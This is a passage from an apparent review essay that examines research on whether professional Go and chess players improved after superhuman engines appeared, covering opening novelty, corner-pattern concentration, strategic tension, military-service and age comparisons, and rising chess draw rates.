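In the remaining tests, the researchers checked whether players' novel moves were simply copied from engines. When they kept only the games in which the novel move was not KataGo's first choice, that move still came earlier in the game after 2016, so players were not only copying the engine's top suggestion. The researchers then had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the archive, dated just before the superhuman engines appeared, so that an opening copied from an engine's games would no longer count as novel. The trend toward earlier novel moves hardly changed.

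That rules out copying whole openings from typical engine games, but little else, because 600,000 moves amount to only 10,000 games of 60 moves each, and a professional at home can use an engine to analyze any position. The comparison again covers the full board, so a combination of corner sequences from two different engine games counts as new.

The tests do not rule out that players memorise many local sequences from engines and combine them differently in every game. Combining them still takes judgement, since a joseki (a standard corner sequence) that suits one board can be poor on another. A professional who chooses well among memorised sequences in a new position is doing somewhat more than copying. Researchers could look for stronger evidence of this by grading only the moves outside common joseki, where players have less memorised material to use. This would require a catalogue of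 joseki, which already exists.

### Fewer corner patterns, earlier departures

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner that the players contested. Patterns that had been popular for years quickly became rare after February 2017, when professionals first got a public engine of the new type. A pattern that had almost never appeared before became the most common, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose to 37%, after staying between 8 and 13% for 15 years.

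The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration. Applied to corner patterns, it is the sum of their squared shares, which equals the chance that two randomly chosen corners from the same year show the same pattern. That chance rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

Players also spent less time on these patterns than before and more on the later game, where preparation with an engine is of little use. This fits TuesdayBornWhale's account of how people play openings on autopilot. Memorisation may therefore also help players by leaving them more time for hard decisions, which grades for the opening do not measure.

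So professionals now depart from previously recorded games earlier, and their games resemble one another more. These findings are compatible because Shin and colleagues compared whole boards with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared single corners with other corners from the same year. If all professionals switch to the same new corner sequence, their games differ from past games and resemble each other. A few corner patterns are also enough to keep whole boards unique. A concentration of 1 in 20 corresponds to 20 equally common patterns, and 20 patterns in each of four corners give 160,000 combinations, even before counting the different orders in which players can reach them. TuesdayBornWhale's practice game, new to the database from move 7 and memorised until move 36, is an example of both trends.

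The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing mostly on the first two moves. These moves largely determine which family an opening belongs to, and players have used few of the possible pairs. Eight pairs cover 90% of the games when mirror images and rotations are counted as the same. For each year, Beheim calculated how much the mix of openings had changed from the previous year. This yearly change rose sharply in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The third to fifth moves show the same pattern.

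Divergence can return to its old level without players returning to the old openings, because the statistic measures change from one year to the next and falls as soon as players settle on a new mix. But Beheim also mapped the first 50 moves of games by their similarity and found no new clusters after AlphaGo. Professionals today use the same families of openings that their predecessors developed in the 20th century. He considers the influence of engines modest compared with the changes of the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had been standard for generations, or those after the Second World War, when many of their experimental openings fell out of use.

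His results fit with those of Choi and colleagues if the engines led players to agree more often on how to continue within each family of openings, while players still start in the usual ways. The first two moves were least varied in 2012 and became somewhat more varied after 2016. The family in which both players begin on star points in neighbouring corners had branched out widely in the years before AlphaGo, but then lost some of its branches.

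The rise in novelty may also be temporary. Shin and colleagues' archive ends in 2021. If professionals kept settling on the same continuations after that, later games should match earlier ones for more moves, and the Novelty Index should fall again.

Go players followed authorities before they had engines. Beheim describes an opening in which one reply by White on the eighth move became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record. Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor in 1996, and it vanished from professional play. Shin and colleagues found slight evidence of something similar in their grades. Professionals' first ten moves improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again, and they suggest that players may have found better openings and given them up without recognising their value. Players can consult an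 engine as an authority on every position, which may be why the profession converged so much faster after 2017.

### Strategic tension

Corner patterns and novel moves both concern the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) tests for a change in style over the first 200 moves, using a measure called strategic tension. Tension is high when the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens in others, and low when the game has split into separate contests that a player can work out one at a time.

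To compute it, the researchers had KataGo estimate which player would own each point at the end of the game. They divided the position into groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are empty areas whose ownership is in doubt. They then added a stone at a random empty point, had KataGo estimate the ownership again, and noted which groups and zones had become safer or weaker. They repeated this several times. Two parts of the board got a strong link if their prospects tended to shift together, whether the shifts favoured the same player or different players. The link was stronger if the two parts were close to each other. Weak groups with few free points around them also got stronger links with neighbouring groups.

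The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all the links between groups. If a disturbance passes repeatedly from group to group along these links, the eigenvalue is the factor by which it eventually grows at each step. Many strong links that feed into one another give a high value.

The researchers divided 1980 to 2026 into periods of about four years. For each period, they averaged the tension at every move across roughly 150 games from major tournaments, then added up the averages. The total stayed fairly level until 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked in 2016–2019. It has since settled below the peak but above its pre-2008 level. Leela Zero, playing with a small amount of search, produces slightly more tension than today's professionals around the middle of the game.

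Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from engines, which is hard to believe for the first part of the rise. They note that this part coincides with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But no program beat a professional in an even game on the full board until AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui in 2015, so professionals in 2008 had little reason to take their style from one. Something else must have started the trend, perhaps the growth of online play and game archives. The linear trend they fitted to the 47 years is statistically significant, but it only establishes that tension rose, not that the rise changed course in 2016. The peak right after AlphaGo is better evidence that engines influenced play.

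Beginners' games have more tension than any other human games, and even more than games of random moves, because beginners fight at close quarters and leave weak groups everywhere. Among amateurs, tension falls steadily as rank rises, so more tension does not mean better play. The researchers use this pattern to argue that professionals changed their style after 2016 and did not simply become stronger. To distinguish beginners' tension from that of modern professionals, they plot games by the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. Beginners fall in one region and modern professionals in another, close to the engines. Professionals have moved toward the engines over the decades, mostly because their games now contain more captures.

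Games since 2016 have remained tenser than games from 2000 to 2015 well after the joseki (standard corner sequences) end, which is some evidence that play has changed beyond the memorised opening. The added tension may still come from the opening. Engines often leave out the last exchanges of a corner sequence, and a player who does the same leaves the corner less settled, which raises the tension for the rest of the game.

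The remaining gap between humans and engines is small. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle their weak groups early to keep the position within the limits of working memory, which engines do not have to do. This explanation is plausible, and many players would recognise it, but the researchers did not test it.

### A grader that resembles the teacher

Professionals study with engines such as KataGo, and KataGo then grades their games. If these engines share a quirk, such as overrating some corner sequence, players who pick it up will get better grades without playing better. A player called gowan raises a version of this objection in Knotwilg's thread, arguing that engines don't play perfectly and so can't have disproved the old ways. Another player, Kirby, answers that people have always judged strength by competition, and that engines are strong by that measure.

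Kirby's answer shows that, overall, the engines play much better than humans. It doesn't show that an engine is right every time it slightly prefers one move to another, and the improvement consists of such slight preferences, worth about 0.6 percentage points per move.

A second engine is only a limited check on KataGo's estimates. Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's and Leela Zero's estimates of who will own each empty point in 50 positions, and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. But the two engines are so alike in design and training that they could share the same mistakes. The researchers also warn that KataGo, used as a reference, may favour similarly designed engines over people.

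Older games provide a more independent check. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that, across 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. For most of that period players had no engine to learn from, and engines of this type train without human games. The players and the engine arrived at the same moves independently, which is hard to explain unless those moves were good. Similarly, Beheim observes that self-taught engines ended up with many of the opening families that people already favoured.

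KataGo's grades are therefore unlikely to be mostly a matter of taste. But Brinkmann and colleagues report that agreement has risen steeply since 2017, when a public engine appeared, and the older games can't show how much of the rise is improvement and how much is imitation. To find out, one would have to compare the results, rather than the grades, of players who studied with engines and players who could not.

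### No comparison group

The archive doesn't allow a comparison with professionals who had no access to superhuman engines, because practically every professional could use one after 2017. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explicit comparison group, and the trend in the 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues lacks one too. Professionals might have improved for other reasons, such as better training, more international play or increased interest in Go after AlphaGo.

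The timing and speed of the improvement are the best evidence in the game archive against a slower cause. Online Go servers appeared in the early 1990s, and large digital archives of games followed. Both gave players far more to study, yet the quality of the first 60 moves hardly changed. If such slow influences had caused the later improvement, it would have begun before 2016 and taken more than a couple of years. Choi and colleagues make the same argument from corner patterns, which had been stable for 15 years before they changed almost at once. The argument is weaker for strategic tension, which was already rising.

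*Computers and chess masters* cites a study in which Korean players who had no access to engines during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Together with the timing, this makes engines by far the most likely cause of the better grades. The trend across the whole profession doesn't show how much of the effect came from AlphaGo's published games and how much from engines that players could run themselves.

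### What the gain is worth

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of win rate over the opening. If a professional with today's average played one with the average from before the engines, the modern player would finish the opening with a win rate of about 68%, by KataGo's estimate.

On an empty board, TuesdayBornWhale's engine gives White a 60% chance of winning when the compensation for moving second is 7.5 points and a 44% chance when it is 6.5. One point on the board is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at the start of the game. By this rough conversion, the total improvement in professionals' opening play since AlphaGo is worth little more than one point of territory.

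Professionals lose far more than this opening gain later in the game. Cerioli and colleagues counted errors, defined as moves that lose more than 3 points on the board, in 200 professional games since 2016. They included only the part of each game in which both sides had a realistic chance, with the win rate between 10 and 90%. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. The error rate was about 5 to 10% between moves 80 and 150, and it approached 15% toward move 190. A game that stays close therefore contains between three and seven errors from move 80 to move 150, and each loses about three times as much as the whole opening gain.

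This supports TuesdayBornWhale's view that the improvement rarely decides games. TuesdayBornWhale had expected the archive to show that people were getting "probably a little bit" better, and was discouraged to find no gain after move 60, in the part of the game that matters most. TuesdayBornWhale knows players who have clearly used engines to improve, but concludes that the typical professional may have learned patterns without understanding them well enough to use them later.

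However, professionals could have become noticeably better in the middle of the game even though the DQI shows no gain after move 60. TuesdayBornWhale argues that the index exaggerates the importance of early mistakes, because the win rate hardly reacts to errors once one side has a clear lead. By the same logic, the index understates the importance of late mistakes and would understate any progress in avoiding them.

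Grading in points on the board avoids this problem. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), a collection of engine-graded professional games, shows that the average loss after AlphaGo fell in points as well as in win rate, so the improvement is not just a product of the win-rate scale. The average doesn't show when in the game players improved, but in the same data, their imitation of engine moves is clearest in the first 50 moves.

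Measuring errors in points can mislead when one side is far ahead. When Cerioli and colleagues counted errors in all positions, engines from computer tournaments seemed to make them four times as often as professionals, on 21% of moves against 5%. An engine that is winning gives away points to keep the game simple, and one that is losing often plays on with hopeless invasions where a person would resign. In close positions, the engines made errors less often than the professionals, on 2.1% of moves against 4.4%. These error rates for professionals cover only games since 2016. Counting errors in points in close positions from earlier games would be the most direct way to find out whether people have improved after move 60.

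## Who improved, and whether seeing the engine's analysis mattered

Professionals had AlphaGo's games to study for a year and a half before they could run a strong open-source engine themselves. If they improved during that time, the published games were enough to learn from, but if they improved only afterwards, the engines must have added something. To find out, researchers have looked at when players improved and compared players who had more access to engines with those who had less.

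### From AlphaGo to Leela Zero

The 2020 paper by Shin and colleagues covers 1,357,523 moves by Korean professionals in official games between January 2014 and March 2020. The researchers divided the moves into three periods: before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, from then until the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and after that. For each period, they averaged the win-rate loss over every block of ten moves.

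In all three periods, the loss starts low, peaks in the early middle game, when groups of stones begin to fight, and falls towards the end as fewer sensible moves remain. The loss hardly changed after AlphaGo's debut. After Leela Zero's release, it dropped clearly for moves 1 to 50 but did not change for moves 51 to 140. A monthly estimate that adjusts for differences between players shows the same timing, with little change for 19 months and then a gradual decline.

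How far into the game the improvement lasts depends on how the researchers counted moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, the conference version of the study, say they counted each player's own moves, so move 50 is about move 100 of the game. The improvement would then last well past the standard corner sequences. But in at least one comparison, the 2020 paper seems to count both players' moves together. Leaving out everything after move 150 removed more than a quarter of that sample, which would be unlikely if each player's moves were counted separately, because a player makes only about 108 moves in an average game. If the main result also counts both players' moves, the improvement ends at move 50 of the game, and memorised openings could explain much more of it.

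### What the analysis tools showed

AlphaGo's game records contain only moves, so players could only guess how it would have answered a different reply. Lizzie, a program that displays Leela Zero's analysis, shows the engine's candidate moves with their win rates, the predicted continuation, and how much the last move lowered the player's win rate.

Professionals used to replay their games together and discuss which moves had been errors. In interviews quoted in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo says this became almost meaningless once an engine could put a number on each move. He calls a drop in win probability from 60 to 40% an error and a drop from 80 to 20% a critical mistake. He also uses the engine to predict what opponents will play early in the game.

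Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn better from AI when they can see the engine's "reasoning process", their term for what these tools display. The display gives no reasons, so players have to work those out themselves, though seeing the moves the engine expects to follow probably helps.

The tools also let players analyze any position they chose. Even an engine that displayed only a single move would have let professionals check every move of their own games, which they could not do with AlphaGo's game records. Players gained this ability at the same time as they gained access to alternative moves, win rates and continuations, so the timing of their improvement can't show which of these helped.

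The lack of visible progress after move 50 also counts against the idea that players mainly learned reasons. An engine shows the same kind of information in the middle game as in the opening, and reasons ought to carry over from one position to another. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and too varied for players to discover new principles in them. If so, players learned most where positions recur, as they would if they were mainly remembering moves. The win-rate scale may hide some progress late in the game, but it is unlikely to hide all progress in the early middle game, when many games are still close.

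### Players in the army

The comparison of soldiers with their peers in the previous section comes from the same study. South Korean men, including Go professionals, have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Soldiers spend most of their time on base, get short leave about every other month and play in at most one tournament a month. They have little time to study and no powerful computer.

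Shin and colleagues compared players who were doing military service when the engines appeared, and who had no access to them for at least six months, with players who were not serving. Their difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

After October 2017, players with access reduced their loss by 0.28 percentage points per move more than the soldiers did, with a standard error of 0.09. Between AlphaGo's debut and October 2017, the difference was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13. The later effect is statistically significant and the earlier one is not, but this doesn't establish that the later effect was larger. The earlier estimate is compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.34 points to an increase of 0.18, so AlphaGo's games alone could have helped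 as much as the engines did later without this comparison detecting it.

In the conference paper's graph, the soldiers' monthly values differ significantly from the baseline only in April 2018. But soldiers play so few games that their monthly averages are noisy, and a modest improvement could go unnoticed.

Military service could have hurt their play even without engines. To check this, the researchers compared players who served in 2015 with players who did not, using only games from before AlphaGo. They found no clear effect, with a difference of 0.08 points and a standard error of 0.09. But openings changed slowly in 2015, so a soldier who missed a year of professional Go missed little. A soldier in 2018 was without an engine and also missed the games and conversations of colleagues who were studying with engines. The 2018 comparison therefore measures the whole effect of being cut off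 from the profession while it was changing quickly, not just the effect of having no engine.

The soldiers' lack of progress is more telling because they were all in their late teens or twenties, and young professionals generally improved the most after the engines appeared.

### An earlier start

Choi and colleagues date the start of the AI period to February 2017, eight months earlier than Shin and colleagues do. That month, an update gave the older Go program Leela a neural network similar to AlphaGo's. They regard this version as the first public program to surpass the best humans. They collected 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, played by 1,241 professionals, mainly from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of each game, 749,190 moves in all, which took about three months of computing.

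Before February 2017, a professional's move lost 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the loss was 0.756 points smaller, adjusting for differences between players and between their opponents. This improvement is close to the rise in the 71-year trend that Shin and colleagues found with KataGo in 2023, but much smaller than the two points that *Computers and chess masters* attributes to Choi's team.

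To see how the improvement developed, Choi and colleagues fitted a line whose level and slope could both change after the release:

quality = −1.007 × After + 0.007 × t + 0.116 × (After × t) + player + opponent

Here t counts quarters from the start of 2015, so the second quarter of 2017 is quarter 10. The negative first number only sets the starting height of the later line. In quarter 10 players were −1.007 + 0.116 × 10 = 0.15 points above the old trend, and by the end of 2019, in quarter 20, they were 1.31 points above it. Before the release their play had improved by less than 0.01 points a quarter.

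According to this line, about four-fifths of the improvement came after Leela Zero's release. We would expect that if the engines caused the improvement, because players needed time to learn how to study with them, and Leela Zero had to train for months after its release before it was strong. But a slow response to AlphaGo's games would look similar. For most of 2016, players had little more than the match in Seoul to study. The Master games followed around New Year 2017, and the self-play games came out less than five months before Leela Zero. If professionals needed half a year to absorb those games, the benefit would fall in the period that Shin and colleagues attribute to open-source engines.

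Choi and colleagues' chosen date doesn't solve this problem, because it falls only weeks after the Master games. Li Zhe's early 3-3 invasion in April 2017 suggests that some professionals were already learning from those games. The best argument for the engines is that the improvement continued for more than two years after AlphaGo retired in May 2017, while players kept getting new material from engines. AlphaGo's games probably started the change, and engines probably account for most of the later improvement.

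Players' moves also matched the engine's first choice more often after the release, which Choi and colleagues take as confirmation that players learned from AI. The increase is good evidence that engines influenced players, but it could also come from players copying the engine's moves. The grades are similarly ambiguous, because Leela Zero assigned them and the South Korean national team trained with Leela Zero.

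### Fewer and smaller errors

Choi and colleagues also counted errors, meaning moves after which the player's win rate was at least 10 points lower than after their previous move. In the first 30 moves, a player made such an error about once every six games before the release and about once every nine games afterwards. A player's largest drop in the opening also shrank, from about 6.5 points to 5.1.

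They conclude that players improved mainly by making fewer and less serious errors, but by their own numbers, most of the improvement must have come from many slightly better moves. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so a gain of 0.756 points per move adds up to 11.3 points per game. Players made 0.055 fewer errors per game. Even if each of those errors had lost 20 points, that would account for only 1.1 points, about a tenth of the total. The smaller worst drop accounts for about an eighth, and the two overlap. Many slightly better moves are what one would expect if professionals replaced their standard openings with ones that the engine rates a little higher.

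### Learning by playing

Engines also gave professionals a superhuman opponent that was always available, so they may have improved through practice alone, without learning from the engine's analysis. Choi and colleagues tested this with a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program. The quality of professional play did not improve after its release, and they conclude that extra training sessions can't explain the later gains.

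But Crazy Stone was rated just under 2,000 Elo, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans. A top professional would have beaten it almost every time and had little reason to practise against it. The test therefore can't show whether practice against a much stronger engine helps.

Chess offers a better test. The first home chess computers played games but, as Choi and colleagues describe them, offered only one move, without alternatives or other information. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied how these machines affected tournament players. The machines went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get one until about 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. Gaessler and Piezunka could therefore compare Western and Soviet players before either group had chess computers, while only the West had them, and after both did.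 Their data cover about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

The two groups developed in parallel before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared again after 1989. Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by an average of 11 Elo points. For two players who were previously equal, this raises the expected score of the one with access from 50% to 51.6%.

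The 11-point effect is an average over everyone who lived in a region where the machines were on sale. In a 1987 market survey, only about one in six West German chess players owned a machine. Tournament players were probably more likely to own one than casual players, but the effect on those who trained with a machine must still have been larger than 11 points.

The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain and depends on how one measures skill. The paper mainly uses Elo ratings, although its technical appendix calls them unsuitable for comparisons across countries and decades. The researchers defend the choice by noting that Soviet and Western players often met at international tournaments. They also had Stockfish grade the moves and calculated the average centipawn loss, the chess counterpart of win-rate loss, measured in hundredths of a pawn. With access,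 players lost 0.36 centipawns less per move, but the standard error was 0.30, so this could be chance. In games between the two regions, access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, much more than 11 Elo points would suggest.

After 1989, Soviet players gained access to chess computers, but they could also travel more freely and play more often in the West, which may explain part of their catching up. Comparing their play with White and Black helps to rule out such general causes. Early chess computers always opened the same way with White, so people usually took White themselves when they trained. If the computers caused the improvement, it should therefore be larger with White. Players with access did improve more with White, by 0.71 centipawns per move compared with 0.38 with Black, although the difference is not statistically significant.

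Chess computers helped most where human opponents were scarce. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player. Players with access to stronger computers also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they had replaced some of their practice against people.

Gaessler and Piezunka expected people who trained with chess computers to be worse at exploiting blunders, because computers don't make the careless mistakes that a tired person makes. A blunder by the opponent raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by about 30 for players with access. Players with access won more often than the others both with and without a blunder. Their higher chance of winning without a blunder left less room for a blunder to raise it, so training with computers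 may not have weakened this skill at all.

Chess players therefore improved with machines that displayed no analysis. This weakens the claim that professionals could learn from Go engines only because they could see the "reasoning process". Go professionals may also have improved by practicing against the engines. But Shin Jin-seo's description of his training is mostly about analysis, and a difference of a few points of win rate in the opening is hard to notice from the result of a practice game.

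### Weaker and stronger players

In the chess study, only players weaker than the best machine on sale that year clearly benefited. Gaessler and Piezunka checked this by treating the machines as 250 or 500 Elo points stronger than they were, so that many players counted as weaker than a machine they could in fact beat. The estimated benefit then became much smaller and often disappeared. Ratings also spread apart less in the West than in the Soviet Union during the 1980s, which fits with weaker players catching up.

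A superhuman engine is stronger than everyone, so even the best players can learn from it. Choi and colleagues found that the top tenth of Go professionals reduced their average loss by up to 45%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49%. Weaker professionals lose more per move to begin with, so similar percentage reductions meant that they improved more in absolute terms, and the gap narrowed but did not close. These figures show how the improvement was distributed, which the 71-year trend did not.

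### Younger and older players

Choi and colleagues had no record of how much each professional used an engine, so they used age as a rough substitute. They expected younger players, who grew up with computers and tend to distrust algorithms less, to use engines more. Players under 27 in February 2017 improved more than older ones, by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, so the difference is unlikely to be just the normal progress of young players.

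The youngest third of players gained 0.34 points more than the oldest third, and the middle third gained 0.25 points more than the oldest. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice also rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, but the difference was only 1.8 points for moves in its top five. The larger difference for the first choice fits with younger players memorising it.

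The difference between age groups was largest in the opening. Over the first 30 moves, younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older ones, but over the first 180 moves they gained only 0.050 more. These averages imply that younger players gained about 0.02 points per move more between moves 31 and 180, which is a tenth of their advantage per move in the opening but adds up to about a third of the total. Choi and colleagues attribute the larger difference in the opening to greater uncertainty at the start of the game, when players have the most options and rely most on convention. But the opening is also where players can memorise the most.

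Older professionals may have used the engines less, or used them just as much but learned less. They had more habits to give up, and Kim Chae-young's account of abandoning what she had learned growing up suggests how hard that can be. Younger players may also have had more time to study. Comparing the age groups can't separate these explanations, and because older players used engines too, the comparison probably understates how much engines helped younger players.

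The advantage seems to have affected results. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of that increase must come from young players maturing while older ones declined. After accounting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated that younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves explain only about a fifth of that rise. The rest could come from better play later in the game, or from something unrelated to engines.

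### China, Korea and Japan

Professionals in China and South Korea improved significantly more than those in Japan. Choi and colleagues treat Japan as the country with less exposure to engines. AlphaGo never played a match there, and an expert they interviewed said that Japanese players adopted engines more slowly, partly because they regard Go as an art.

They also cite Google searches for AlphaGo, on a scale where China scores 100, South Korea 92 and Japan 4. These scores are a poor measure of how much professionals studied with engines, because they reflect public interest in one program that nobody outside DeepMind could use. Google is blocked in mainland China, so the Chinese score comes from an unusual minority. Countries also differ in how they train professionals. The national comparison agrees with the comparison by age, but records of which players used an engine, and for how many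 hours, would make it much more convincing.

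## Chess records: accuracy, AlphaZero's ideas and the variety of play

Chess data include which games players asked an engine to analyse, information missing from the records of professional Go. Chess also has far more players and games. But there is no clear date when chess engines became superhuman, so comparing play before and after is less informative than it is in Go.

### A slow takeover

Until 2017, the strongest Go program available to professionals was much weaker than they were, but soon afterwards it was much stronger. Chess engines overtook people more gradually. *Computers and chess masters* gives the rating of the best engine on the market for each year. It was 2712 in 2002, the level of a world-class grandmaster, and 2872 in 2006, about the highest any person has reached. Engines and people are mostly rated in separate pools, so these dates are approximate.

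When AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, grandmasters had trained with superhuman engines for about ten years. Its ideas reached them in stages. DeepMind released 10 of its games at first and about 200 more a year later. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same type, came out in 2018, and Sadler and Regan's book in January 2019. Stockfish, the engine that most players use, got a neural network in September 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most tournaments. It is therefore hard to tell which of these events caused any change in chess after 2017.

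### Champions and their opponents over 125 years

In *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used chess to study how mental performance changes with age and between generations. They measured how often each player chose a modern engine's top move in more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played over nearly 125 years, up to 2014.

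Players improved until about the age of 35 and then levelled off, according to ChessBase's *Chess and scientific research*. Later generations also played better than earlier ones at the same age. Performance "increased steadily over the course of the twentieth century", the researchers wrote in a passage quoted by Nautilus. The rise became steeper in the 1990s. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the share of best moves rose by more than 8 percentage points between about 1995 and 2010.

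Engines became useful to strong players in those years, but so did databases and the internet, which gave everyone access to games previously scattered over books and private collections. Magnus Carlsen became world champion despite growing up in Norway, which had little chess tradition. Professionals also play many more games than they did a century ago (Medical Xpress, 2020). Selection may contribute too, because the study follows champions and their opponents. As more people took up chess seriously, the best of them would have been stronger even if training had never improved.

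The long rise before the 1990s also shows that players can improve a great deal without engines. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* finds signs of this in 150 years of high-level games. White gradually gained more from moving first, and the opening phase seems to have grown longer. The paper attributes these changes to players collectively learning more about the game.

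Strittmatter and colleagues found that chess players reached a high level at younger ages over time. They found that this came from cohort effects, meaning that people born later played better than their predecessors had at the same age. A period effect would instead have raised everyone active in a given year, whatever their age. In Go, established professionals improved within a few years of getting engines, which looks like a period effect. The pattern in chess fits better with young people learning more as they grew up. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that they gained experience faster, perhaps because of digital training.

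The record for the youngest grandmaster also fell quickly after Bobby Fischer's was broken in 1991. Fischer had earned the title in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Engines probably helped, but the growing number of tournaments at which young players could qualify for the title may have helped too.

The share of best moves is an imperfect measure of progress. As in Go, it rises when players copy the engine's top-ranked move from several equally good ones. It also rises if players aim for simple positions, where the best move is easier to find.

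### The top 20 since 1985

*Computers and chess masters* covers the later period in more detail. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci studied the 20 highest-rated players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish to grade 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. Their main measure, accuracy, scores a player's moves in each game from 0 to 100, based on the winning chances the player gives away.

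The best players' accuracy changed little until the 1990s, then rose until the early 2010s and levelled off. It had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. That is weak evidence that engines caused the rise, because anything else that grew over the same decades, such as the number of games in databases, would also correlate with accuracy. The share of best moves increased by only about 2 percentage points between 1995 and 2010, a quarter of the increase that Strittmatter and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from the samples, since their own included all the top players, while Strittmatter and colleagues followed only the champions and their opponents.

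In the 1990s, only the juniors improved suddenly. A statistical search for abrupt changes placed their jump around 1999, when engines were becoming as good as the best humans and many homes were getting the internet. Juniors were about 200 rating points weaker than the overall top 20, so they had more to learn, and they were still forming their habits.

The accuracy of the best players and the juniors did not jump after AlphaZero. It fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic and faster time limits. Players over 65 improved suddenly in the mid-2010s, but that was before the new engines appeared, and the records contain few of their games from the earlier years.

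Elite players may still have learned from the neural-network engines despite this result. The researchers left out the first ten moves of every game because top players memorize them. Go professionals improved most clearly in the opening, and leaving out those moves would hide part of any similar improvement in chess. The best chess players also had less room to improve, since some already averaged 97% accuracy over a year.

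### Whether players took up AlphaZero's ideas

A change of style can also fail to show up in accuracy scores. Carlsen, who said that AlphaZero had made him a different player, went unbeaten in 125 elite games between July 2018 and October 2020, a period in which he often gave up material for long-term activity. His accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career but below his level in 2012 and 2013. Sacrifices lead to complicated positions in which good moves are harder to find, so he may have become a more dangerous opponent even though his accuracy was no higher.

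González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta asked in 2022 whether players had adopted AlphaZero's ideas, and later papers disagree on how much they established. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites them for the statement that AlphaZero has influenced the style of professional players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) credits them only with raising "preliminary questions" about whether people have been adopting its ideas. The more cautious wording seems safer, because researchers have to look at the ideas themselves, and it is difficult to define an idea so that a computer can count it.

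A program can easily count how often players advance the rook's pawn far up the board toward the enemy king, but the number depends on which openings are popular, so a fair comparison would use the same openings before and after December 2017. It would also have to allow for a trend that was already under way, and for players who picked up the idea from Leela Chess Zero or from one another. Even a clear rise would only show that players push the pawn more often. To show that they understood the idea, one would have to find that they push it mainly where an engine rates the move highly, and that they play the resulting positions well.

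Players also choose moves for reasons unrelated to how good the moves are. *Computers and chess masters* cites work by Lappo and colleagues, who found that familiarity, a move's reputation and a player's own past success with it affect what top players choose. Analysis with engines also changed how often top players entered certain positions. If Carlsen wins with a new idea, others may copy him without having looked at AlphaZero's games.

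### More draws at the same ratings

The best recent evidence of a broad change in chess comes from game results rather than moves. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) analysed 3.9 million tournament games at slow time limits. They compared the five years before March 2020 with the period from September 2021 to November 2023. The share of draws rose from 23.6% to 27.7%, while ratings hardly changed.

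Ratings don't show an improvement that all players share, but a rise in draws can. Suppose two equal players each win 38% of their games against each other and draw 24%. If both get better and now win 36% each and draw 28%, each still scores half the points, and neither rating changes. Go has almost no draws, so its results would not show a shared improvement in this way.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove read the extra draws as a sign of better play, because strong players draw more often than weak ones. Among pairs of players who met in both periods with the same colours, draws rose by 4 percentage points at given ratings, as much as in the whole sample, so the rise does not come from different people playing after the pandemic.

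The researchers then looked for the earlier rating at which players had the same pattern of wins, draws and losses as players with a given rating after the pandemic. They found that

earlier equivalent = 559.9 + 0.792 × later rating

A player rated 2000 after the pandemic performed like a player rated 2144 before it, a gain of 144 points. For a player rated 1700, the gain was 206 points. The formula fits ratings from 1700 to 2300. If it also held above 2300, the gain would disappear at about 2690, close to the level of the world's best players. This would agree with the lack of progress that Bilalić and colleagues found in the top 20.

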